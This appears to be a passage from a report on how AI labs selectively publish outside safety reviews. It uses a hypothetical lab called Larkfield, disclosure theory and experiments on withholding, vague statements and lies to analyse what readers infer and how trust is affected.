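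Only honest labs report more than 18 criticisms, so readers take those reports literally. An honest lab with 40 critical findings gets an estimate of 56 percent, which is correct. A persuader with 50 critical findings gets 74 percent, although the true figure is 50. An honest lab with no critical findings also gets 74 percent, although the true figure is 100, because readers can't tell it from a persuader. Honest labs with excellent results therefore lose the most.

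Dziuda also finds that persuaders exaggerate more when readers expect honesty. Another of Dziuda's findings is that readers do better if they have a good idea of how many arguments to expect, so they may even prefer a less well-informed expert. If Larkfield's reviewers had time for only a few tests, their findings would be less precise, but readers could estimate more accurately how many findings Larkfield had left out.

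*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) describes a similar tactic for senders with a lot of data. It finds that a sender does best by picking a possibly exaggerated claim and then showing a large body of evidence with the mix of results expected if the claim were true. Suppose a safe model resists 80 percent of attacks and Larkfield's resists 40 percent. Out of 1,000 recorded attacks, Larkfield could publish all 400 that its model resisted and 100 of the 600 that succeeded. The published set would look like 500 attacks on a safe model. Publishing only the 400 resisted attacks would look implausible, because even a safe model fails to resist 20 percent.

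Readers can't detect this unless they know that there were 1,000 attacks, which is one argument for public registers of tests. The same paper warns that senders benefit from having more data even when it adds little information, so they may collect too much when it is cheap. This seems likely with automated tests of AI models, because a lab can run thousands and choose among the results.

### Why selection cannot mislead careful readers on average

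None of these tactics can change the average belief of readers who know the lab's policy and update correctly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, describe this as a fundamental property of Bayesian updating: the belief a person expects to hold after seeing new evidence equals the belief held before. If x stands for whatever the lab might publish, including nothing, then

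P(safe) = Σ P(x) × P(safe | x),

where the sum covers every possible x. The left side is the belief before publication, and the right side is the average belief afterwards. A reader who expected to become more confident once the reviews came out ought to be more confident already.

Suppose now that readers know every lab has ten reviews and room to publish three. About 97 percent of the time, the lab publishes three favourable reviews, and readers' belief in safety rises from 80 to 83 percent. In the other 3 percent of cases, it can't find three favourable reviews, and belief falls to 0.2 percent. On average, belief stays at 80 percent.

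Policies differ in how well they separate safe models from unsafe ones. Using the same figures:

| Policy, known to readers | Average belief when the model is safe | Average belief when it is unsafe | Average over all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish, whatever the results | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Publish three favourable reviews of ten | 83% | 69% | 80% |
| Publish all ten | 94% | 23% | 80% |

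Compared with full publication, selective publication leads careful readers to trust safe models less and unsafe models more, while their average trust stays the same. In the example, trust in safe models falls by 11 percentage points and trust in unsafe models rises by 46. These changes balance because the example has four safe models for every unsafe one.

A lab that knows more than its readers may reasonably expect to do better than the average. Kartik and colleagues show that when two people start from different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. Suppose Larkfield is 95 percent sure that its model is safe and readers are 80 percent sure. If Larkfield promises to publish one review whatever the result, readers will be 89 percent sure after a favourable review and 57 percent sure after a critical one. Larkfield sees a 78 percent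 chance of a favourable review, so it expects readers to end up about 82 percent sure on average. A lab that privately put the chance of safety at 50 percent would expect readers to fall to about 76 percent. Confident labs therefore have more reason to promise full publication, and making that promise may suggest that a lab is confident.

If selective publication does lower average trust, some other mechanism must be the cause. The three main candidates are readers who update incorrectly, later discovery, and what selection suggests about the lab's candour.

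Mistaken readers may trust a lab too much. If readers assume that the three chosen reviews are the only ones, their belief in safety rises to 97 percent when it should rise to 83 percent. Selection then raises average trust, because careful readers' caution only partly offsets this effect. Mistakes lower average trust only if readers are too suspicious, for example if they treat any sign of selection as proof that the hidden reviews were terrible.

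Later discovery of withheld reviews can damage a lab more if it has relied on credulous readers. If these readers learned that the lab's other seven reviews were critical, their belief would fall from 97 percent to 1 percent. Careful readers' belief would fall nearly as far, from 83 percent, but they had already allowed for this possibility, so such discoveries do not lower their average belief across all labs. The lab may also face penalties unrelated to readers' estimates of safety. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years.

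The risk of such penalties changes what firms publish. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, when hiding information is costly, adding a second sender makes the first disclose more. The first sender expects the second to correct any false impression, so it gains less from hiding information. By this reasoning, an evaluator who publishes independently could make a lab more open about its other reviews. But when disclosure is the costly act, adding a second sender means each discloses less, because each relies more on the other.

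Penalties for hiding bad news can also lead firms to disclose less good news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that the risk of lawsuits has this effect. If investors expect a firm to report bad news for fear of being sued, they take its silence as a good sign, and the firm has less need to advertise its successes.

### What partial publication suggests about candour

In the next example, trade secrets or the danger of misuse sometimes stop candid labs from publishing everything, while strategic labs publish what makes them look good. Suppose candid labs publish nothing with probability 0.3, part with probability 0.2 and everything with probability 0.5. For strategic labs, the corresponding probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Readers initially think the two kinds of lab are equally common.

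When a lab publishes part of its reviews, the chance that it is candid is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. The chance is 0.71 if it publishes all of them and stays at 0.50 if it publishes none, because candid and uncandid labs publish nothing equally often. With these numbers, partial publication leaves a lab with a worse reputation for candour than publishing nothing does.

The averaging result also applies to candour. The probability readers assign to a lab being candid still averages 0.50 across all labs, but for an individual lab that switches from silence to partial publication, it falls from 0.50 to 0.29.

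This ordering depends on the assumed chances, and other chances are just as easy to defend. How bad each policy looks depends on how often candid labs adopt it compared with strategic ones. Suppose candid labs behave as before, and strategic labs still publish everything 20 percent of the time but otherwise prefer silence to partial publication. If strategic labs are silent more than 48 percent of the time, silence looks worse than partial publication. In another plausible case, candid labs publish in part 70 percent of the time because they nearly always have to remove something, perhaps instructions for defeating a safeguard.

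| Assumption | Candid labs: nothing, part, everything | Strategic labs: nothing, part, everything | Chance that a lab is candid after nothing, part, everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.71 |
| Strategic labs usually stay silent | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.71 |
| Candid labs usually have to redact | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.20, 0.64, 0.50 |

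In the last row, partial publication is the best sign of candour, ahead of even full publication. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether partial publication reduces trust more than silence does. The answer depends on why labs usually hold material back and on whether readers can tell a redaction made for safety from one that protects the lab's image. Changing the reader's initial belief about candour does not affect the order. In the starting case, a reader who initially puts the chance that the lab is candid at 80 percent ends at 80 percent after silence, 62 after partial publication and 91 after full publication.

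A reputation for candour also makes later good news more persuasive. Suppose a candid lab would commission three reviews and publish them all, while a strategic lab would commission ten and publish three favourable ones if it got that many. Readers see three favourable reviews but don't know which kind of lab published them. If they think the lab has a 71 percent chance of being candid, the reviews have a likelihood ratio of 2.3, compared with 1.4 if they think the chance is 29 percent. A lab that damages its reputation with one partial disclosure therefore benefits less from its next favourable review.

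### Publishing only mild criticism

Strategic labs have a reason to build a reputation for candour because it is valuable. Beyer and Dye (2012), in *Reputation management and the disclosure of earnings forecasts*, modelled two kinds of manager. Forthcoming managers disclose every earnings forecast they receive, while strategic managers disclose a forecast only when it serves their interests, taking into account both the share price and their reputation. According to Kellogg Insight, Northwestern University's business school magazine, the model implies that managers can improve a poor reputation by releasing unfavourable forecasts. A good reputation can later make it easier to deceive investors.

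Publishing mild criticism is the least damaging way for a lab to do this. In the earlier example, publishing a damaging review raised a reader's belief that Larkfield is candid from 50 to 91 percent, because strategic labs rarely publish such reviews. They may publish mild criticism far more often. If candid labs always publish it and strategic labs do so half the time, the reader's belief rises only to 67 percent. If strategic labs always publish it too, the belief stays at 50 percent.

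Mild criticism can even count against a lab. Suppose that 40 percent of reviews contain only mild criticism and 30 percent contain something serious. Half of labs are candid and publish their reviews in full. The other half are strategic, and they publish the mild reviews and cut the serious ones down to their mild passages without marking the cuts. Readers then see only mild criticism from 40 percent of candid labs and 70 percent of strategic ones, so a lab that publishes only mild criticism has a 36 percent chance of being candid.

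Publishing serious criticism remains a good sign of candour as long as strategic labs avoid doing it, but labs may have other reasons to publish it. Teoh and Hwang (1990), in *Non-disclosure and Adverse Disclosure as Signals of Firm Value*, describe an equilibrium in which strong firms disclose bad news and withhold good news, while weak firms do the opposite. A lab confident that its model will prove safe in use might publish a harsh review because a weaker lab could not risk doing the same. In that equilibrium, publishing bad news is evidence of strength rather than candour, since strong firms are selective too. Teoh and Hwang add that compulsory disclosure could make it harder for firms to convey strengths they can't credibly disclose, because a firm that has to publish its bad news can't signal strength by publishing it.

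## Laboratory experiments on how readers interpret missing information

Selective publication can't mislead careful readers on average, because they allow for what a lab leaves out. Economists have tested whether real people read this carefully. In a typical experiment, one participant (the sender) learns a number and decides how much to reveal about it, but can't lie. Another (the receiver) then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is high, and the receiver earns more when it is accurate. Similarly, a lab wants its model to look safe, and its readers want to know whether it is.

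### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied the simplest case, in which senders either reveal their information or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions. They therefore seem to have withheld information more because they expected receivers to be lenient than because they misunderstood the game.

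*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) used a similar game for part of an experiment with 158 people in Munich. In each of 15 rounds, the sender drew a whole number from 0 to 5, all equally likely, and faced a new anonymous receiver. A closer guess gave the receiver a better chance of winning €8 instead of €1. For 78 of the participants, the sender could only state the exact number or say nothing.

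These senders almost always hid a 0 or a 1, hid a 2 about 60 percent of the time, and disclosed higher numbers more than 80 percent of the time. When they said nothing, the number averaged 1.25, and receivers guessed 1.65 on average. A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would have guessed 2.5, so receivers made about two thirds of the correct adjustment.

The average combines two large groups of guesses. Many were close to 1, which is about right, and many were exactly 2.5, as if silence carried no information. The paper is inconsistent about which group was larger. It reports in one place that 57 percent of receivers were sophisticated, but its figures for the separate treatments imply that 57 percent were naive.

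In the earlier calculation for a single report, labs could hide the worst sixth of scores when one reader in five was trusting. If half of readers are trusting, labs can hide the worst third. With six possible numbers, that would mean hiding only the lowest two, 0 and 1. The Munich senders hid nearly half of their numbers, partly because many of them also withheld a 2.

### Vague statements

The other 80 participants in Munich played a version in which the sender could also name a range containing the number. Senders with a 2 most often said "between 2 and 5." Senders generally named a range from their true number up to 5, although those with a 1 more often said nothing. Larkfield's statement that its safeguards were "effective in most attempts" is the same kind of message.

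A sceptical receiver should assume the lowest number in the range, as with Grossman's apples, while a trusting one guesses the middle. The table shows what the model used by Deversi and colleagues implies for a sender whose number is 2. The last column assumes equal numbers of sceptical and trusting receivers.

| What the sender does | Trusting receiver's guess | Sceptical receiver's guess | Average |
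|---|---|---|---|
| Says "between 2 and 5" | 3.5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Says "2" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Says nothing | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

For this sender, a partial answer is better than silence with any receiver, and better than the full truth if the receiver is trusting. Receivers' guesses fit this quite well. Across all vague messages and silences, they guessed a quarter of the way up the range on average, while the true number was only 13 percent of the way up. For "between 2 and 5," a guess a quarter of the way up would be 2.75.

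Not every sender took advantage of this. The average guess was 2.85 when senders could be vague and 2.66 when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. Among senders who followed the most profitable strategy, the averages were 3.40 and 2.87. Deversi and colleagues think these skilled senders are a better model of firms, which usually have more experience and more at stake. They seem to be a better model of AI labs too.

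Senders disclosed something 51.5 percent of the time when vague statements were banned, compared with 75 percent when they were allowed. Trusting receivers still made smaller mistakes under the ban, because silence misled them less than a flattering range did. Some consumer organisations already have such bans. Germany's Stiftung Warentest gives each product both an exact mark and a label such as "very good," and firms may not quote the label without the mark. In the United States, Consumer Reports does not let companies publish selective excerpts from its reports. Outside reviewers of AI labs could ask for similar terms.

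### Evidence picked from a larger pool

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a lab that publishes three of its ten reviews. The 414 participants, students at Columbia and New York University, played 30 rounds with changing partners and earned about $30 each. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and saw a pool of balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. Red urns had 45 percent As and 10 percent Ds, and yellow urns the reverse. The sender could show the receiver one ball from the pool in some sessions and up to three in others. The pool held 10 balls, 50 balls, or only as many as the sender was allowed to show. The receiver knew the size of the pool and stated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned one point for each percentage point of that probability.

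Suppose the receiver sees a single A. If the sender had only one ball, the probability that the urn is red is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82.

If the sender had 50 balls, even a yellow urn would have produced at least one A with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent. So if every sender shows the best ball, the A gives almost no information and the right answer is 50 percent. The receivers' average answer was 82 percent in the first case and 64 percent in the second. They understood that a sender with 50 balls could be choosy, but they didn't lower their answers enough.

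Some of the remaining optimism was justified, because not all senders picked their best balls. Farina and colleagues therefore compared receivers with an ideal reader who knew how senders behaved. When messages were of similar quality but came from a bigger pool, receivers lowered their answers by 64 to 80 percent as much as this ideal reader would have. They therefore showed partial selection neglect, the tendency to treat the evidence one sees as all the evidence or a random sample of it. Farina and colleagues list Enke's 2020 experiment among earlier studies of this error, most of which had no sender trying to sway the people judging the evidence.

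Receivers made errors of similar size about selected evidence and about silence. When a sender without a larger pool to choose from showed nothing, receivers guessed 10 points too high in the one-ball sessions and 15 too high in the three-ball sessions. When a sender filled every slot from a larger pool, receivers guessed between 5 and 12 points too high. Selection caused more error overall because it happened more often. Senders with a pool of 10 or 50 filled at least 95 percent of their slots, while those without a larger pool left about a third empty. A law requiring labs to publish some outside review might therefore do little about selection, because a lab with plenty of reviews would have published a favourable one anyway.

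Senders earned more by showing selected evidence. In the sessions with three balls from a pool of 50, 71 percent of senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, showing their best balls, and earned 65 points a round. Another 17 percent avoided misleading the receiver, often showing poor balls when the urn was yellow, and earned 51 points, about a fifth less. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse." They resemble the candid labs in the earlier examples. Partners were anonymous and changed every round, so these senders could not build a reputation that might have made up the difference.

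The amount of selection also matters for receivers. Farina and colleagues measured how closely receivers' answers tracked the colour of the urn, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The result was 0.59 when senders could show all three of their balls, 0.62 when they could show three of 10, and 0.15 when they could show three of 50. Choosing three of 10 did no measurable harm, partly because a sender who can't find three good balls among 10 reveals a lot by showing poor ones. Readers may therefore be reasonably well informed when a lab picks three of 10 outside reviews to publish, but probably not when it picks three test results out of thousands.

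In the earlier Larkfield example, three favourable reviews picked from ten should raise a reader's belief in the model's safety from 80 to 83 percent, or to 97 percent if the reader ignores the selection. A reader who made 64 to 80 percent of the correction would reach 86 to 88 percent. These figures are only illustrative because the experiment used different evidence, but they suggest that Larkfield would gain more from selection than the theory of careful readers predicts.

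### One fact shown and another hidden

Labs often publish results on one risk and leave out another. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* comes closest to testing this situation. Senders in the experiment had either one or two attributes they could disclose, and having two made them disclose more unfavourable information. Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of a hidden attribute, especially when the other one had been disclosed.

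Receivers did not become more suspicious. If Larkfield published good results on cyberattacks and nothing on biological weapons, readers like these receivers would not connect the two decisions, even though Larkfield might expect them to wonder about the omission. Senders' fear of suspicion did more to make them disclose bad news than receivers' actual suspicion did. This is evidence against the idea that partial disclosure makes people more distrustful of the missing part than complete silence does, at least when they are judging the facts rather than the sender's character.

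### A market for AI systems with hidden quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested partial disclosure about AI itself in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. They recruited 330 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each participant made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence. The systems were replaced after every decision, so participants could not find a good one and stick with it.

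Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, and bad ones, which the researchers call "lemons," only 15 percent. Depending on the condition, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. All the good systems had high scores for accuracy in testing, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose faults came from poor training data. The researchers compared three disclosure regimes:

- **None:** participants saw only the systems' names.
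- **Partial:** participants also saw each system's accuracy score, so they could rule out most of the bad systems but not all of them.
- **Full:** participants saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, and could identify every good system.

The researchers tested full disclosure only with nine bad systems, on 30 people. Each of the other six conditions had 50.

The design lets one calculate how often delegation would succeed if a participant always chose at random among the systems that looked best. The last column shows the measured gain from accuracy scores, converted from coins into correct answers.

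| Bad systems out of ten | Success with no disclosure | Success with partial disclosure | Extra correct answers per ten decisions, partial against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Partial disclosure therefore beat no disclosure when three or six systems were bad, but made no clear difference when nine were. In that last condition, three of the four high-scoring systems were bad, and participants would have done better to ignore the market, since earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55 percent right on their own. Full disclosure did much better than partial disclosure in that condition, adding about three correct answers per ten decisions over no disclosure. How full and partial disclosure would have compared when fewer systems were bad is unknown.

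Accuracy scores helped people choose better systems when they delegated, but did not make them delegate more often. Across the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure conditions, participants delegated about 60 percent of decisions when three systems were bad, 48 percent when six were, and 33 percent when nine were. They adjusted too little, using AI too rarely when most systems were good and too often when most were bad. They also misjudged how many systems were bad, and their estimates did not improve significantly over the 30 decisions.

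Even with full disclosure, participants delegated only 57.7 percent of decisions, although they could choose a system that was right 90 percent of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust may explain this, but they did not test these explanations. In this report's terms, the disclosure was highly credible but produced limited trust. Similarly, people might rely on a lab's model less than the evidence justified even if the lab published every outside review.

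The experiment doesn't show that selective publication helps labs or their readers, because no seller chose what to publish. The researchers applied the same publication rule to every system, so sellers could not hide a bad system's low accuracy score. This is more like a regulator requiring all labs to publish results from one standard test than a lab picking its best results. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they trusted the sellers. The paper contradicts itself on whether participants with access to scores knew how many systems were bad, which makes their mistakes harder to interpret.

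### What makes people more sceptical

Knowing how much evidence exists had the clearest effect. Receivers who saw an A lowered their answer by 18 points when they knew it came from 50 balls instead of one. Farina and colleagues told everyone the size of the pool so that wrong guesses about it could not explain the results. Readers of a system card usually lack this information, and a lab could provide it in one sentence stating how many outside reviews it had commissioned.

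Receivers also improve with experience. In Munich, they became more sophisticated over the 15 rounds, and senders adjusted to them. Farina and colleagues saw receivers become more sceptical in many of their treatments, but senders often became more selective at the same time. Receivers were still too optimistic in the last 15 of the 30 rounds, which supply the main results. According to Deversi and colleagues, some older experiments reached full disclosure after enough repetitions. Those experiments had several receivers and used auctions, so something other than each person's scepticism may have produced the result.

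The kind of feedback probably matters too. Farina and colleagues showed receivers every ball the sender could have used, so receivers could see what the sender had left out. In the AI market, participants learned only whether each answer was correct, and their beliefs about the market barely improved.

Readers react less to a visible gap than one might expect. When a sender stayed silent, receivers in Munich guessed well below 2.5, so they inferred something from the gap. But Farina and colleagues found that participants made errors as large about empty slots as about selected balls, and in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* a missing second attribute did not make people more suspicious. Readers may therefore be less wary when they see a blacked-out paragraph than when the lab says it withheld seven of its ten reviews.

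### Do expert readers resemble these participants?

None of these experiments tested the people who read system cards closely, who include safety researchers, journalists, officials and staff at rival labs. These readers are probably more likely than students guessing the colour of an urn to belong to the sophisticated group. They may know which tests a lab usually runs and notice when one is missing. They can also compare a system card with the previous one, ask the reviewer what happened, and remember a lab that misled them, whereas the receivers faced a new partner every round.

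Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee good reasoning about incomplete information. Erlei and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and others in which radiologists made better decisions with an AI system's help when its signal was certain, but failed to update properly when it was uncertain. They also cite a study in which endoscopists rationally combined AI advice with their own judgement. Both groups used systems of verified quality, and nobody was choosing which results to show them, so neither study tests whether experts can recognize and allow for selective disclosure.

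Experts also face problems that the participants did not. They seldom know how many tests a lab ran, and they may not learn what it withheld for years, if ever. System cards are also long and technical. Deversi and colleagues describe an experiment in which senders had to disclose a number but could write it as a long sum. Senders with low numbers did this, and it fooled some receivers, who were overconfident in their ability to work out the answer. Experts could make the same mistake with a 200-page system card.

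Most people never read a system card and hear about it through news reports or social media. A sceptical expert can warn them, but a headline may repeat only the lab's favourable summary. These people probably resemble the experiments' participants more closely than experts do, and they are the audience with whom a lab has most to gain in the short run by publishing criticism selectively.

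## Experiments on admitting and concealing faults

In most of the experiments on missing information, participants guessed a hidden fact but were not asked what they thought of the person who hid it. Psychologists have studied trust separately, by having people admit, withhold or lie about bad news and measuring how much others then trust them. The two kinds of experiment can produce different results, because someone can guess generously about a missing fact and still distrust the person who withheld it.

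### Refusing to answer a question

The closest test of openly withholding information against full disclosure comes from John, Barasz and Norton (2016), who ran seven experiments on people who decline to answer a question. In the first, 126 participants read questionnaires completed by two people and chose which one they would rather date. One person had answered "frequently" to unpleasant questions, such as whether they had ever failed to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. The other had given equally bad answers to some questions and ticked "choose not to answer" for the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *On job applications and dating websites, it’s better to reveal* (2016), 64 percent preferred the person who answered everything. On the facts alone this was the wrong choice, because the person who held back could at worst have been just as bad.

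In another experiment, participants chose between two job candidates who had been asked for their lowest exam grade. One said F and the other declined to answer, and 89 percent of participants hired the one with the F. In Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), John explained that she had first expected participants to assume the worst about the missing grade. Instead, they guessed that it was better than the F, but they considered the candidate who admitted the F more trustworthy, and that mattered more to them than the grade. If readers treat AI labs the same way, they could suspect that a blacked-out paragraph about Larkfield's model is fairly mild and still trust Larkfield less than a lab that published something terrible.

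The reason for the gap also mattered. In two of the experiments, participants rated a third person, who seemed to have answered every question but had some answers missing because of a computer fault. They were most interested in the person who answered everything, less interested in the one affected by the fault, and least interested in the one who refused to answer. So missing information reduced interest by itself, and choosing to withhold it reduced interest further. *Study suggests hiding personal information judged the worst by others* (2016) reports that even hiding something flattering led to worse judgements. A lab could therefore be judged badly for harmless redactions, though a gap that clearly results from someone else's decision, such as a legal order, may hurt it less.

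People have no money at stake when they state preferences on a questionnaire, so John and colleagues also ran a trust game with money. One player received $5 and could send any part of it to a second player. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the second player decided how much to send back. First players sent less when they knew their partner had refused to answer questions.

People do not seem to expect this penalty. When participants imagined that they occasionally smoked marijuana and an employer asked about drugs, 70 percent chose not to answer, although participants playing the employer preferred applicants who admitted it. John suspects this is because people who admit a fault see the shocked reaction at once, while people who withhold it rarely see the trust they have lost. The same could easily happen inside a lab, which would see a bad headline about a published critique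 the next morning but would not easily notice researchers slowly losing confidence in it.

These experiments compare partial disclosure only with full disclosure. They don't include a person who refuses the whole questionnaire, so they can't show whether partial disclosure is worse than none. Such a person might seem more evasive, or might just seem private. The people who refused to answer some questions gave no reason, whereas labs usually cite trade secrets or the risk of misuse. Readers who believe that reason may react more as participants did to the computer fault.

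### Gaps that nobody asked about

John limits the finding to situations where people expect an answer. If an interviewer never asks about drugs, they won't notice that an applicant has kept quiet about them, and John says keeping quiet is then the better strategy, at least in the short run.

In a field experiment, *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (Lane and Zhou, 2022), researchers sent out 12,301 job applications and varied what they told employers about the applicant's degree classification, the British-style grade for a whole degree. Unraveling theory implies that employers should assume the lowest grade when an applicant leaves it out. Employers did not, and leaving it out hurt applicants less than the theory predicts. The result is more convincing than one from a laboratory number-guessing task because real employers were deciding whom to contact. Some of them may not have noticed that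 the grade was missing.

Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Business School studies* (2015) contrasts people with firms. It compares John's finding that people distrust those who withhold answers with the experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin on silent senders, and concludes that businesses get the benefit of the doubt when they leave out bad news. But the two sets of experiments measured different things. Jin and colleagues measured participants' guesses about the hidden fact. When John's team measured such guesses, participants were generous too, guessing that the hidden grade was better than an F. They were harsh only when they rated the person. The comparison therefore does not show that people would judge a lab, or any other company, more kindly than they judge a person for visibly refusing to answer.

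For AI labs, the effect on trust depends largely on whether readers notice that something is missing. Withholding a review that nobody knew about should not reduce trust until someone discovers it. A marked redaction, or an announced review with no published findings, is more like an unanswered question. When British members of parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report, the company was in roughly the same position as John's job candidates, except that it could explain the redactions.

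### Candid messages about vaccines

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a case closer to technical risk than dating or job applications, as public bodies had to decide how openly to discuss the drawbacks of a product they wanted people to use. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of such openness on representative samples of Americans and Danes, totalling more than 13,000 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Some participants read vague communication about a vaccine, and others read messages that openly described its features, either good or bad.

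Messages that were open about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Aarhus University's press release about the research, goes further, reporting that vague reassurance lowered acceptance. It adds that openness about neutral and positive facts increased support for the vaccine.

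The same message therefore moved belief in the product and trust in its promoter in opposite directions, as in the arithmetic example where Larkfield published a damaging review. Whether a lab would find this worthwhile depends on whether it is thinking about this quarter's sales or the next time it needs to be believed.

Petersen argues that disclosure is better in the long term because people who hesitate over a disclosed drawback have a reason that the authorities can still discuss with them, and because the authorities will need trust again for later vaccinations. This is a plausible inference from the results, but the experiments did not test it. They also did not include an authority that said nothing. Of the messages tested, vague reassurance most resembles a lab's own soothing summary of a review. The results suggest that such a summary is a poor choice, since it reduces trust without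 making the product more popular.

Other evidence is mixed. In two British experiments, one on COVID-19 vaccines and one on nuclear power, participants read either a persuasive message or a balanced one. They found the two messages about equally trustworthy on vaccines, and the balanced one more trustworthy on nuclear power. In both experiments, people who started out neutral or negative trusted the balanced message more. However, the persuasive message on nuclear power produced stronger support for nuclear power. If this pattern holds for AI, publishing criticism will increase a lab's credibility most among its sceptics and may have little effect on its existing admirers.

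People's stated views on transparency can also differ from how they react to it. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61 percent of those, or about a fifth of the whole sample, felt that key information had been missing. Yet when respondents ranked messages by trustworthiness, one that gave both benefits and harms in absolute numbers ranked no higher than one that gave only the benefit, expressed as a relative risk, which makes it look larger. People may resent omissions in general but fail to notice a particular one, as the experiments on inference would predict.

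Admitting doubt does not always increase trust. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, began saying that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out, although the scientific consensus is that there is none. An international team tested the new message on nearly 3,000 Americans. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that the message made vaccines seem riskier and made people less willing to have them. It also reduced trust in health authorities, according to the University of Erfurt, which took part in the research. The evidence did not support the doubt the CDC expressed, so the study is hardly a test of honesty. But it does mean that a lab can't count on gaining trust just by sounding uncertain, or by publishing criticism that informed readers know to be wrong.

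### When the truth comes out later

A lab that publishes only good news risks being contradicted. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested a similar risk with 328 British adults. Participants read a government announcement that either sounded certain about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked or acknowledged uncertainty, and then received conflicting information.

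Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated fell more among participants who had read the announcement that expressed certainty. Both differences were 0.34 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56). If the changes follow a bell curve, a random person from the "certain" group would have lost more trust than a random person from the "uncertain" group about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. The effect of this single announcement was modest, but it came from overconfidence alone, since participants did not learn that the government had hidden anything.

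The effects of an outright lie can last longer. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a trust game with what they thought was a single partner. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it on, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers had scripted the partner's moves, so everyone saw the partner return nothing in the first two rounds and $9, half of the total, in each of the other five. Participants saw these choices even in rounds when they kept their money.

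Before the first two rounds, half of the participants also received notes in which the partner falsely promised to return $12. Before the third round, participants received a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both or neither. The table shows the estimated effects, in percentage points, on the share of participants who passed their money. It omits the apologies for simplicity. The last row combines two of the estimates that Schweitzer and colleagues report.

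| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Projected long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lies, no later promise | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| New promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| New promise after earlier lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |

Immediately after the two bad rounds, the lies made no difference, because few people in either group passed their money. The difference appeared during the recovery, when people who had only lost money began to trust the partner again once they saw fair behaviour, while many of those who had also read the lies held back. A promise greatly sped up recovery when there had been no lies, but did little after them. The apology had no significant effect in either case, though Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it did not mention the deception and offered no compensation. At the end, participants rated the partner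 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had read lies and no later message gave an average of 2.2, compared with 3.5 among those who had received no messages.

A real partner who lied in the first two rounds would have earned roughly $4 more in each of them, but about $2 less in each of the next four, so the profit would have been about gone by the end of the sixth. (The figures in the paper's text and table differ slightly.) Seven rounds are too few to support the claim that trust "never fully recovers", which rests on a projection. However, the experiment made trust easier to regain in one respect, because participants kept seeing the partner's good behaviour even when they did not take part, whereas customers who leave a lab may never notice that it has improved.

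Selective publication differs somewhat from both of the partner's offences. A lab that publishes two favourable reviews out of four without comment has said nothing false, and readers who later learn about the others may feel less deceived than the participants who read those notes. The case would be much closer to the partner's offences if the lab had said that it publishes its outside reviews, or had called the two "our external testing." Then the main harm might be that readers give less weight to the lab's later transparency, which a poll taken the week after the scandal would not show.

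Schweitzer and colleagues also describe a 2004 experiment by Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks in which participants watched an interview with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology led to more trust than a denial when the accusation was of incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was of dishonesty. By that reasoning, a lab would do well to admit that it had missed a flaw and to deny that it had hidden one, though the denial would create a new risk if the hidden review later came out.

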